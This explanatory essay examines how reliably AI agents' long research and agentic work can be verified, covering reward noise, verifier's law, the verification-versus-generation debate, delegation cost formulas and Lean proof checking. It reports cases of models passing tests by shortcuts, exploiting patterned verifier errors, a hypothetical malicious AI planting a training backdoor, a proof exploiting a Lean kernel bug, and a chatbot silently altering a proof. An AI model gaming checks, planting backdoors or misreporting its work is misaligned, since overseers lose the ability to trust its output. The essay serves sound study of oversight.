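# Whether AI work on long research, strategy and agentic tasks can be reliably checked

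## What a verifier is and what makes one reliable

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents now attempt software projects, research and business analysis that would take a skilled person days or weeks. Verification means deciding whether the result is correct, or good enough to use. People need that verdict before they rely on an agent's work. AI developers also use such verdicts to train the next model, so an error in checking can carry over into that model.

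Suppose a company that makes kitchen appliances asks an agent for a market study that would take an analyst two weeks. The company wants to know how many people in Germany would buy a countertop dishwasher, who already sells one, what price to charge, and whether to enter the market. The agent delivers forty pages the same afternoon. An assistant can open the citations and redo the sums. A retail expert can object that the study ignores the plumbing in rented flats, though a second expert may think the point trivial. Only sales, a year or more later, would show whether the main recommendation was right, and there will be no sales to judge it by if the study advises against entry and the company stays out.

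### The basic terms

The agent in this example is the generator, the model or system that produces the work. The verifier is whatever judges that work. Researchers often use the word only for a neural network that grades answers, but Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* applies it to programs, trained models and human judges. The broader sense suits the market study, where the verifier combines a link checker, a spreadsheet, one or two experts and perhaps the sales figures.

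A long-horizon task takes many dependent steps, typically days or weeks of skilled human work, though an agent may need only hours. To measure the length of most of its test tasks, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then estimates the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not count work as long if anyone could split it into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour math problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, while debugging a complex system counts as long because each fix exposes a new problem.

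Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

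A verifier can accept bad work, which is a false positive, or reject good work, which is a false negative. A verifier that rarely makes one error may often make the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers. In one study, a program and a language model each graded answers to the same 500 competition math problems. The program, which compared each answer with the key by fixed rules, produced 10.4 percent false negatives and no false positives. The language model produced 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives.

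Rule-based errors can have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used math checkers on systematically altered answers, and found that a stray period or line break at the end of an answer caused most of the errors.

Checks also differ in whether they judge the final result (outcome checks) or the steps that led to it (process checks). For software, the usual outcome check is a suite of tests run against the finished code. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) points out that tests can confirm that a repair works, but an agent that copied the original repair from the internet passes just as well as one that located the bug. Whether the copied repair is a false positive depends on what the developer wanted from the exercise. Gupta and Joshi similarly argue that if the goal includes valid reasoning steps, a check is wrong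 to accept a right answer reached by wrong steps.

An outcome check can be worthless when what matters is the process. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations for a decision, counting ties as half. A verifier that looked only at the decision scored 0.504, no better than chance, because faithful and unfaithful explanations both contained the right decision. A market study has a similar problem. Its outcome won't be known for a year, so a reviewer has to check the process instead, looking at whether the agent opened the sources it cites and whether its prices came from real shops.

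### Three uses of a verdict

The simplest use of a verifier is to accept or reject one piece of work. Suppose that 30 of every 100 market studies are good, and that the verifier accepts 20 percent of the bad ones and rejects 10 percent of the good ones. It passes 27 good studies and 14 bad ones, so about a third of the approved studies are bad. How much this matters depends on the consequences of each error. A false negative takes up another afternoon of the agent's time, while a false positive may lead to a failed product launch. When checking is weak, the generator has to be right nearly every time. In a note on the limits of its time measurements, METR (2026) puts the required success rate at 98 percent or more for some tasks that demand reliability and are hard to verify.

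A company can also ask for many attempts and let the verifier choose among them, which is known as best-of-N. The verifier then needs to rank the attempts well, but its scores can be wrong in absolute terms. A grader who takes twenty points off every study still picks the same one. False positives do much more damage, especially when good attempts are rare. If one attempt in a hundred is good, a verifier that passes 90% of good studies and 20% of bad ones will approve 90 good studies and 1,980 bad ones out of 10,000. More attempts make it more likely that at least one study is good, but a random pick from the approved studies is still good only about once in 23 tries.

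*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) treats producing candidates and selecting among them as separate problems. Its experiments on coding tasks compare verifiers ranging from one that accepts everything to a full set of tests.

A verifier that ranks candidates well may not be as good at filtering a large pool for good examples. The Qwen Team compared several language models as graders of whole software projects, with up to four candidate projects for each of 104 tasks and the original tests as the reference. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best candidate 67.3 percent of the time, against 54.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when the team kept every project above a fixed score, DeepSeek's selection did slightly better on the tests, averaging 0.611 against 0.595. That gap is small and therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that one accuracy figure cannot describe a verifier for every purpose.

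The third use is to reward a model in training, and this is where a verifier's errors are hardest to predict.

### How verdicts train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task and a verifier gives each attempt a reward. The training step makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the others less likely. In a common version, the program normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a verifier gives two of eight attempts a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.25. The normalized reward is about +1.73 for the two accepted attempts and about −0.58 for the other six. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every normalized reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

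One of the two kinds of reward, the verifiable reward, comes from an automatic check, such as an answer key or a test suite. Developers collect problems that already have a key, let the model practice on them, and hope that the skill carries over to problems without one. Kim calls the key privileged information because it is available during practice but not when someone uses the model. Automatic checks are cheap to run and need no human to grade each answer. But math checkers sometimes reject correct answers, so Kim overstates their accuracy in writing that such a program exactly matches the human judge it replaces.

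A preference-based reward is based on human opinion, which developers collect by asking people to choose the better of two answers or to rate each one. Paying people to grade every attempt in a training run would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments and use its score as the reward. This needs no answer key and works for anything people can have an opinion about, including a market study. But the reward model learns what people approved of, which may differ from what was true or useful. In the most common form, Kim notes, it receives only the answer, without the additional evidence a human judge might use. A study could earn a high score with confident prose and neat charts.

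The Qwen Team calls a reward model a static and lossy copy of what users want, and instead used the reactions of engineers at its own company as they worked with a coding assistant. That signal is more direct but lopsided, because people complain about bad work and say little about good work. Excluding opening requests, an AI judge (a language model that grades text) labeled 76.6 percent of the engineers' replies neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive.

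How much error can training absorb? If the errors are random, there is a simple answer. Good work earns a reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and bad work earns one at the false-positive rate. The difference between them is the signal the model learns from:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

For the verifier in the market-study example, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.7. Its verdicts still favor good work, but less strongly than a perfect verifier's would, so in theory the model learns more slowly. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below zero they push the model toward bad work. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow learning, although under a fixed training budget they can also lower the model's final performance.

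The formula breaks down when errors follow a pattern that the model can learn to produce, such as a phrase that always wins approval. The false-positive rate then climbs during training as the model uses the phrase more often. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a perfect arithmetic checker. Random errors and patterned false negatives mostly delayed learning, while patterned false positives could stall it or destroy the skill, sometimes even when the initial error rate was very low. A verifier that wrongly accepts one study in a hundred may therefore be good enough to approve single studies but do serious damage as a training reward, if the kind of bad study it accepts is easy to write.

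### Wei's five conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a blog post from July 2025, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this verifier's law and names five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
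- Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. A smaller outer hexagon is better by definition, and a computer can measure thousands of candidates almost at once.

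The market study meets hardly any of these conditions. People can agree on whether a figure matches its source, but two competent analysts may still disagree about the recommendation because one is more willing to take risks. An expert needs hours to read the study, and sales take a year to come in. The company could hire more experts to read more studies, but it cannot launch the dishwasher a thousand times. Sales figures are also noisy, since a rival's price cut can sink a product that a careful study rightly recommended. The study comes closest to meeting the ranking condition, because readers can often say which of two studies is better without agreeing on whether either is good enough. An AI judge would be fast and could read many studies, but its verdict would still be an opinion, and it would make errors of its own.

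Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gave a similar list in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the task should be resettable, efficient to repeat and rewardable. Wei's list leaves the first condition implicit. A model can start a math problem over, but a company that has entered a market cannot go back and see how the alternative would have turned out.

Length alone does not cause these failures. A two-week programming job with a precise specification and thorough tests can meet most of Wei's conditions. METR's original tasks were of this sort, self-contained and scorable by a program, but METR warns that most jobs are messier. In its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. Finishing week-long tasks on METR's scale therefore does not show that a model can do a week of market research.

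Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a test suite. The company could do a little of this by asking the agent to study an old launch whose sales the company already knows. But the agent might know the sales too, and one launch would provide little evidence.

It is less clear how far to trust verifier's law. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But Wei adds that benchmarks without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so few cases could have contradicted the law. METR's November 2026 update gives a somewhat better test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of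 the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the law, but two tasks are a small sample, and the models may lag on them for other reasons, such as a lack of good examples to learn from.

### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

Wei's conditions describe the task, and the Qwen Team adds three qualities of the checking signal itself. Scalability is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply in the amounts training requires. Faithfulness is how fully the signal reflects what the user actually wants. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay faithful on unusual or hostile inputs, and as the generator gets better at producing outputs the verifier accepts.

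Faithfulness is difficult even when no one is trying to cheat, because people often cannot spell out what they want until they see it missing. The appliance company may not realize it cares about repair costs until it reads a study that leaves them out. Robustness is a separate problem, because a verifier with low error rates on a sample of ordinary work can have much higher ones on work from a model trained against it.

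The team argues that most existing methods achieve only two of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Software tests are scalable and relatively robust, but check only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but too slow and expensive to scale.

This is a useful rule of thumb, but the paper does not measure all three qualities for each method. The best AI judge in its comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best of the candidate software projects in 70.4 percent of tasks, so it was faithful only to a degree, and the reference it was measured against was itself a set of tests. Tests were also less robust than the rule implies, since models in the team's training runs often passed them by taking shortcuts until the team added a monitor of the process. The experts who disagree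 about rented flats cannot both be faithful to the same intent. It makes more sense to treat each of the three qualities as a matter of degree.

How much of each quality a verifier needs depends on its use. A company that commissions one market study a month can rely on an expert reader, because it hardly needs scalability and the agent has not trained against that reader. The same expert could not supply the rewards for a training run, since even the small arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues needed 256 verdicts at every training step.

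## When checking work costs less than producing it

Paying an expert to check a market study makes sense only if checking it takes much less work than writing one. Many AI researchers expect this to be the normal case. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He wanted AI systems to do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. If people can judge this research faster than they can do it, they can leave the research to AI systems and spend their time judging it.

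Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, put the claim more strongly. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he wrote that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." The sentence comes from a list of disagreements that he mostly stated without arguing for them.

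Leike gives several examples of work that is easier to judge than to do. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and if their judgments were worthless, promotions would be random. Leike's best numbers come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet when the conference sent some papers to two separate committees, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time.

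That agreement is less impressive than it looks. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5 percent of them, mostly because they rejected the same ones. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike concedes that the figures support the principle only for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

### Problems with quick checks

The principle has its formal basis in complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose the appliance company wants a delivery route that visits 40 shops and is shorter than 3,000 kilometers. A clerk can check a proposed route in a few minutes by ticking off the shops and adding up the distances. Finding such a route may be much harder, because there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders in which to visit 40 shops.

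Computer scientists place this problem in a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" can come with evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without evidence. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

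Even if those researchers are right, the gap between solving and checking may be small in practice. The theory concerns how the hardest cases behave as problems grow. The Computational Complexity blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that modern software can often solve, or nearly solve, practical cases of the hardest problems in NP, such as route planning.

The quick check also works in only one direction. If a consultant tells the company that no route under 3,000 kilometers exists, nobody knows a quick way to confirm it in general. Market studies contain many similar claims, such as that no rival sells a countertop dishwasher for under 200 euros. A single product listing can refute that claim, but no single document can confirm it. It is just as hard to confirm that a study has no serious errors.

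For software, a formal result supports the principle. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, shows a precise sense in which finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone else proposes.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) points out that NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theory therefore supports the intuition only for problems that are easy to check.

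Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since the program can just print a word and stop. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever." The checker would therefore be wrong about that program.

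Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Hillel Wayne concludes in the newsletter Computer Things that no perfect bug finder can exist, but adds that a check may still be possible for specific kinds of programs and inputs.

Several readers of Wentworth's post replied that the comparison is lopsided because the writer has to produce only one program, while the verifier has to handle every program. A verifier that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls would correctly approve the one-word program. It would never accept a program that runs forever (no false positives), but it would reject many programs that halt (many false negatives).

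Some work is harder to check than to produce. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes seems to require finding them, which is very slow. The check becomes easy if the person who made the number also provides the two primes. The time a check takes therefore depends heavily on the evidence that comes with the work. An appliance company, for example, can check a price in a minute if it comes with a working link, but may have to search for an hour if it doesn't.

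### Asking again, and the adversary

Christiano answered in the comments under the halting post with an everyday example, making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do this by making a twelve-inch pile, but judging whether a 6.0000001-inch pile qualifies takes precise instruments and an agreed definition of "tall." Christiano argued that a buyer who receives such a pile doesn't need the instruments and can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a buyer who wants a program that halts can send back any program whose behavior is unclear.

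Wentworth replied that the hard cases come from an adversary who searches for work that will fool the verifier. An adversary would hand over work that looks clearly good instead of a doubtful pile of sand, so the buyer would see no reason to ask again. Wentworth also argued that reviewing seems easy only because reviewers do not have to catch everything. If missing one error in a paper carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under such a rule either.

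Leike also concedes that a malicious AI writing training code could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, just by choosing the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. Leike adds that if reviewers don't dare run the code before approving it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw.

Christiano also replied that a flaw may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so a second AI could search for flaws and people could confirm them. He asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to confirm. Wentworth answered that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence against such flaws, because people would mostly fail to notice them, and suggested looking at a contest for deliberately confusing code. Christiano proposed looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours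 to confirm, and settling disputes about software by carrying out the attack. He had also looked at some results from a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

Another reader objected that fixing every flaw an AI reports does not show that no flaws remain. This seems right, so the second AI can lower the share of bad work that gets through but cannot certify that the work it passes is sound.

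Wentworth has shown that checking work is not always easier than producing it, and that checking is much harder when the generator is trying to fool the verifier. This does not mean that ordinary work is hard to check. Christiano's replies are strongest when a test can settle the dispute, such as running the program. For the market study, a second AI could point out that the demand estimate ignores the plumbing in rented flats, but no experiment would settle whether that matters enough to change the recommendation.

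### Flaws that buyers miss

Wentworth also disputes the everyday evidence. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) predicts that research into almost any household good, such as a keyboard, desk or refrigerator, would reveal flaws that make life worse and would be worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice the flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to remove them. Nutritional supplements, an example from Leike's own list, are a similar case. Consumers cannot test them without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor ones.

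In the comments, Wentworth described a product that needs 100 workers to do their parts correctly. If the product fails, a worker who built one small part may never learn whether that part was at fault, because finding out would be a large project in itself. Similarly, if a dishwasher launch failed, the person who wrote the market study might never learn whether the study was at fault, since the price or the advertising could also have caused the failure.

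One commenter replied that Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is *easy*, when the actual claim is that checking is *easier than* producing. People can tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Another commenter who knows Christiano's views said that the post misdescribes them. A reader responded to Wentworth's example of choosing a refrigerator by pointing out that the obstacle is the lack of a precise statement of what makes one refrigerator best for a given person, not a lack of computing power. That seems the most important objection for business work, because a company that cannot say what a good study would contain has trouble both writing and checking one.

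Wentworth tested one everyday case, a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which causes warm air to leak in from elsewhere. Wentworth predicted that a second hose would widen the temperature difference between outdoors and indoors by at least 50 percent. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports an improvement of 10 percent with the fan on low and 19 percent with it on high. Christiano had guessed 33 to 43 percent.

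The measure was poor because the room was about 13 degrees Fahrenheit cooler than the air outside even with the machine off. Relative to that baseline, one hose on the high setting cooled the room by 2.6 degrees and two hoses cooled it by 5.1, roughly the doubling that Wentworth had expected. But Wentworth chose this analysis after seeing the data and warned readers to be suspicious of it. A commenter added that one hose had already made the room comfortable, so a buyer might reasonably prefer the cheaper machine. The test is weak evidence that household goods are full of unnoticed flaws, but it is better evidence about how much work checking takes, since examining one claim about one appliance required thermometers all around a room, a control run and a second analysis.

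### What a check can cost

None of these examples tells the appliance company whether to hand over its next study. For that, it has to compare costs:

- G is the cost of generating one attempt.
- V is the cost of checking one attempt.
- *a* is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts.
- *q* is the share of accepted attempts that are good.
- L is the loss from acting on a bad study.
- H is the cost of writing the study in-house.

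If the company keeps requesting attempts until the verifier accepts one, it needs 1/*a* of them on average and pays G + V for each. It then still runs a risk of 1 − *q* that the accepted study is bad. Handing over the work pays when

(G + V)/*a* + (1 − *q*)L < H

Suppose the company counts everything in hours of skilled work. An attempt takes 1 hour to generate and 8 to check, the verifier accepts half of the attempts, and 90 percent of the accepted ones are good. A bad study does 100 hours' worth of damage, and writing a study in-house takes 40 hours. The company spends an average of (1 + 8)/0.5 = 18 hours getting an accepted study and expects to lose another 0.1 × 100 = 10 hours to the risk that it is bad. The total is 28 hours, so handing over the work saves 12 hours on average.

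If checking takes 25 hours instead of 8, the total rises to 62 hours and the company should write the study itself. Checking a study still takes less time than the 40 hours needed to write one, but the company has to check two on average to get one it accepts. With the other numbers unchanged, checking has to take less than 14 hours, about a third of the writing time. If checking takes as long as writing, handing over the work never saves time, even if the company accepts every attempt.

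A mistake that loses more hours has a similar effect. With 8-hour checks and a loss of 300 hours, handing the study over takes a total of 48 hours. But the formula assumes that the company's own studies are always good, which makes writing in-house look better than it is. If 5 percent of them are bad, writing the study in-house takes 40 + 0.05 × 300 = 55 hours, so handing it over takes less time. Christiano makes the same point when he remarks that nobody could write papers under a death penalty for errors.

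The formula can also estimate the effect of Christiano's advice to send back unclear work. Suppose a strict reader accepts only a quarter of the attempts, and 98 percent of those are good. With a loss of 300, the total falls from 48 to 42. Unclear studies are also quick to return, since the reader can stop at the first step that makes no sense. If this cuts the average check to 5 hours, the total drops to 30. But if the agent learns to write bad studies that look clear, and only 90 percent of the accepted studies are good, the total rises to 54, more than the original 48.

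### When good attempts are rare

The acceptance rate and the quality of accepted work both depend on how often the generator succeeds. Take a verifier that accepts 90 percent of good studies and 10 percent of bad ones. If *p* is the share of attempts that are good, then

*a* = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) and *q* = 0.9*p*/*a*

The table applies these formulas with the original costs, which are 1 hour to generate, 8 to check and 100 for a bad acceptance.

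| Good attempts | Attempts accepted | Accepted attempts that are good | Cost of handing over (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 97% | 15 |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 28 |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 65 |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 132 |

The same verifier saves money in the cases at the top of the table but not in those at the bottom. Handing the work to an agent is cheaper than doing the 40-hour study in-house only if at least 36 percent of the attempts are good. A company may therefore save more on a hard task by using a better agent than by using a better verifier.

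In the bottom row, faster checks alone would not be enough. Even if checks took no time, the total would be 75 hours, because two thirds of the accepted studies would still be bad. Greater accuracy alone would not be enough either. If the verifier accepted only 1 percent of bad studies, 83 percent of the studies it accepted would be good, but the company would have to check about 18 attempts for each one it accepted, for a total of 183 hours. The total falls below 40 hours only if checks are that accurate and also take almost no time. Some software tests come close to this. AI judges are fast but tend to make more errors.

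In a discussion of the essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike argued that a verifier's precision (the share of accepted work that is good) matters much more than its recall (the share of good work it accepts), because extra computing power can make up for poor recall by producing more attempts. The argument holds when a machine does the checking, but when a person does it, each additional attempt takes hours that computing power cannot replace.

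In the same discussion, Wentworth argued that only a tiny fraction of all the ten-page proposals that would convince a reviewer are correct, because correctness is an extra requirement on top of being convincing. A system that searches for convincing proposals should therefore mostly find bad ones. Christiano replied that the same argument applies to human authors, who manage to write good proposals anyway, so it must leave out something important about how authors work.

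Christiano thought the length of the evaluation mattered more. If the evaluation is short, he argued, fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work, but doing good work soon becomes easier as reviewers take longer and well-informed critics point out holes. That is plausible, though nobody in the discussion measured it. If it is true, the company faces a trade-off, because each additional hour of checking raises V but lowers the share of bad work that the verifier accepts.

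### The cost of reconstructing someone else's reasoning

Two arguments from 2026 suggest that V grows as tasks get longer. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) discuss researchers who delegate most of their labor to AI agents, and argue that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to check. They believe that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. The writer comes to understand the script while writing it, but a reviewer first has to work out what the writer was trying to do, then compare each step with that plan and decide whether any departure is a mistake or a harmless variation.

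According to Feng and Liu, once the agent has a plan, the effort needed to generate work grows roughly with its length. The effort needed to check it also grows with the depth of its reasoning, meaning how many inferences rest on earlier ones. Suppose the market study multiplies the number of German households by the share without a dishwasher, then by the share that would pay 300 euros for one. A reader can confirm the multiplication in seconds. But if the last share came from a survey of homeowners, it may be badly wrong for tenants, and the reader will discover this only by tracing the number to its source. The error would then affect the demand figure and every conclusion based on it.

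Feng and Liu conclude that a researcher who checks properly does nearly as much mental work as one who works without an agent. If so, V in the cost formula would be close to H, and delegation would hardly ever save work. They argue this from the structure of the task and do not time anyone. Leike's conference figures point the other way, with 12 hours of reviewing for more than 1,000 hours of writing. But conference reviewers do a different kind of checking, since they do not rebuild a paper's experiments and largely trust that the authors ran them as described. A company that has no such trust in its agent would need much more than 12 hours of checking.

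The argument is also weaker when the outcome can be checked well. The clerk who adds up the distances on a delivery route does not need to know how anyone found the route. Reconstructing the reasoning takes a lot of work when there is nothing else to judge, as with a market study before any sales come in.

The effort needed to check work can vary even within one project. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post would rather do a step alone than have another programmer take over in the middle of a task, but finds a finished feature much faster to review than to build. But judging whether it was the right feature to build requires knowing the plan for the whole project.

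Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, applies the problem to science as a whole. Writing a plausible paper used to take so much time and skill that the effort filtered out a lot of bad work. AI has reduced that effort without reducing the effort of checking by a similar amount. Ma doubts that better AI will close the gap on its own, because a stronger generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while a stronger verifier still has to work through each one separately. This argument depends on AI checkers staying well behind AI writers. Ma's evidence is that current systems miss many of the serious errors in manuscripts, but future systems may miss fewer.

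Ma is most useful for explaining why checking a paper takes so much work. An author knows which evidence supports which claim and what each claim assumes, but much of this is lost when the author turns it into prose. Every reader who wants to check the paper has to reconstruct it, so ten careful readers do the same work ten times. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint," a diagram that links each claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions, so that readers could check one link at a time. Ma has built a prototype.

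In the formula, a blueprint raises G a little and lowers V a lot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it adds 2 hours to the time needed to generate a market study and cuts checking from 25 hours to 8. The total falls from 62 hours to 32, and handing over the work saves time again. But an agent can draw a false link as easily as it can write a false sentence, so the company would still have to open the survey and check who was surveyed.

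## Software tests and proof checkers

A reader of Ma's blueprint still has to check by hand that the evidence supports each claim. In mathematics, a computer can do this. In Lean, a programming language, a person or an AI system can write out a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a program to check every step. Proof checkers like Lean are the most reliable verifiers in use, but people still have to settle some questions themselves.

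### What a proof checker guarantees

A Lean file contains a theorem, stated in Lean's notation with every term precisely defined, and a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a step, or can add an extra axiom, so anyone who relies on the file has to check for both.

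If the kernel works correctly, every statement it accepts follows from the axioms. But it rejects many sound arguments because human proofs skip steps that Lean requires. The author can then fill in the missing steps and try again.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which AI settled in November 2026, shows how much work such a check can save. An ant walking along the edges of a cube can get from any corner to any other in at most three edges. A polytope is a similar flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its flat sides are called facets. Hirsch asked whether the ant ever needs more than *n* − *d* edges on a polytope with *n* facets in *d* dimensions. For the cube, this limit is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope on which the ant needs about 5 percent more edges than the limit. The polynomial conjecture is the weaker claim that the number of edges needed on any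 polytope is at most some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*² × *d*.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) describes how an online collaboration of mathematicians tried to settle the conjecture in 2010, and how a paper that OpenAI released on November 24 disproved it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts believed the result without looking at the proof because OpenAI had supplied a Lean certificate, so checking took her almost no effort.

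The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, on July 25, 2026. The disproof exploited a flaw in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

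According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious file could have used the bug to "prove" any theorem. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that one file could exploit both the Lean bug and a separate bug in nanoda. A second checker therefore helps but does not remove the risk. An honest author is unlikely to hit such a flaw by accident, but an AI system that searches for any file the checker will accept is more likely to find one.

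### Whether the formal statement says what its author meant

Lean checks the proof of the statement in the file, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

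A mistake that makes the formal statement false is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes the statement easier to prove does more damage. If a formal definition of "polytope" also included shapes that geometers don't count as polytopes, a counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture might be easy to find, and Lean would accept it.

Checking the formal statement can itself be a large job. Lean users share a library of definitions that human experts have checked, but it does not yet cover all of mathematics. The Xena blog describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond that library. When the company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines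 of AI-written definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most exotic of these definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof passed Lean's check, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

A Lean file may also prove something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture. The checks are still worth having. The three papers that OpenAI has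 since retracted because of a sign error had no Lean code.

Running a proof checker usually takes little human effort but can take a lot of computing. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and a blogger who tried to check it ran out of memory. Finishing the check took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a formal proof may not establish that the written proof is correct, even when the theorem is the same. They wrote a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative for every *x* between −1 and 1. When they asked a chatbot to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without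 mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user could easily have concluded that the original argument was sound.

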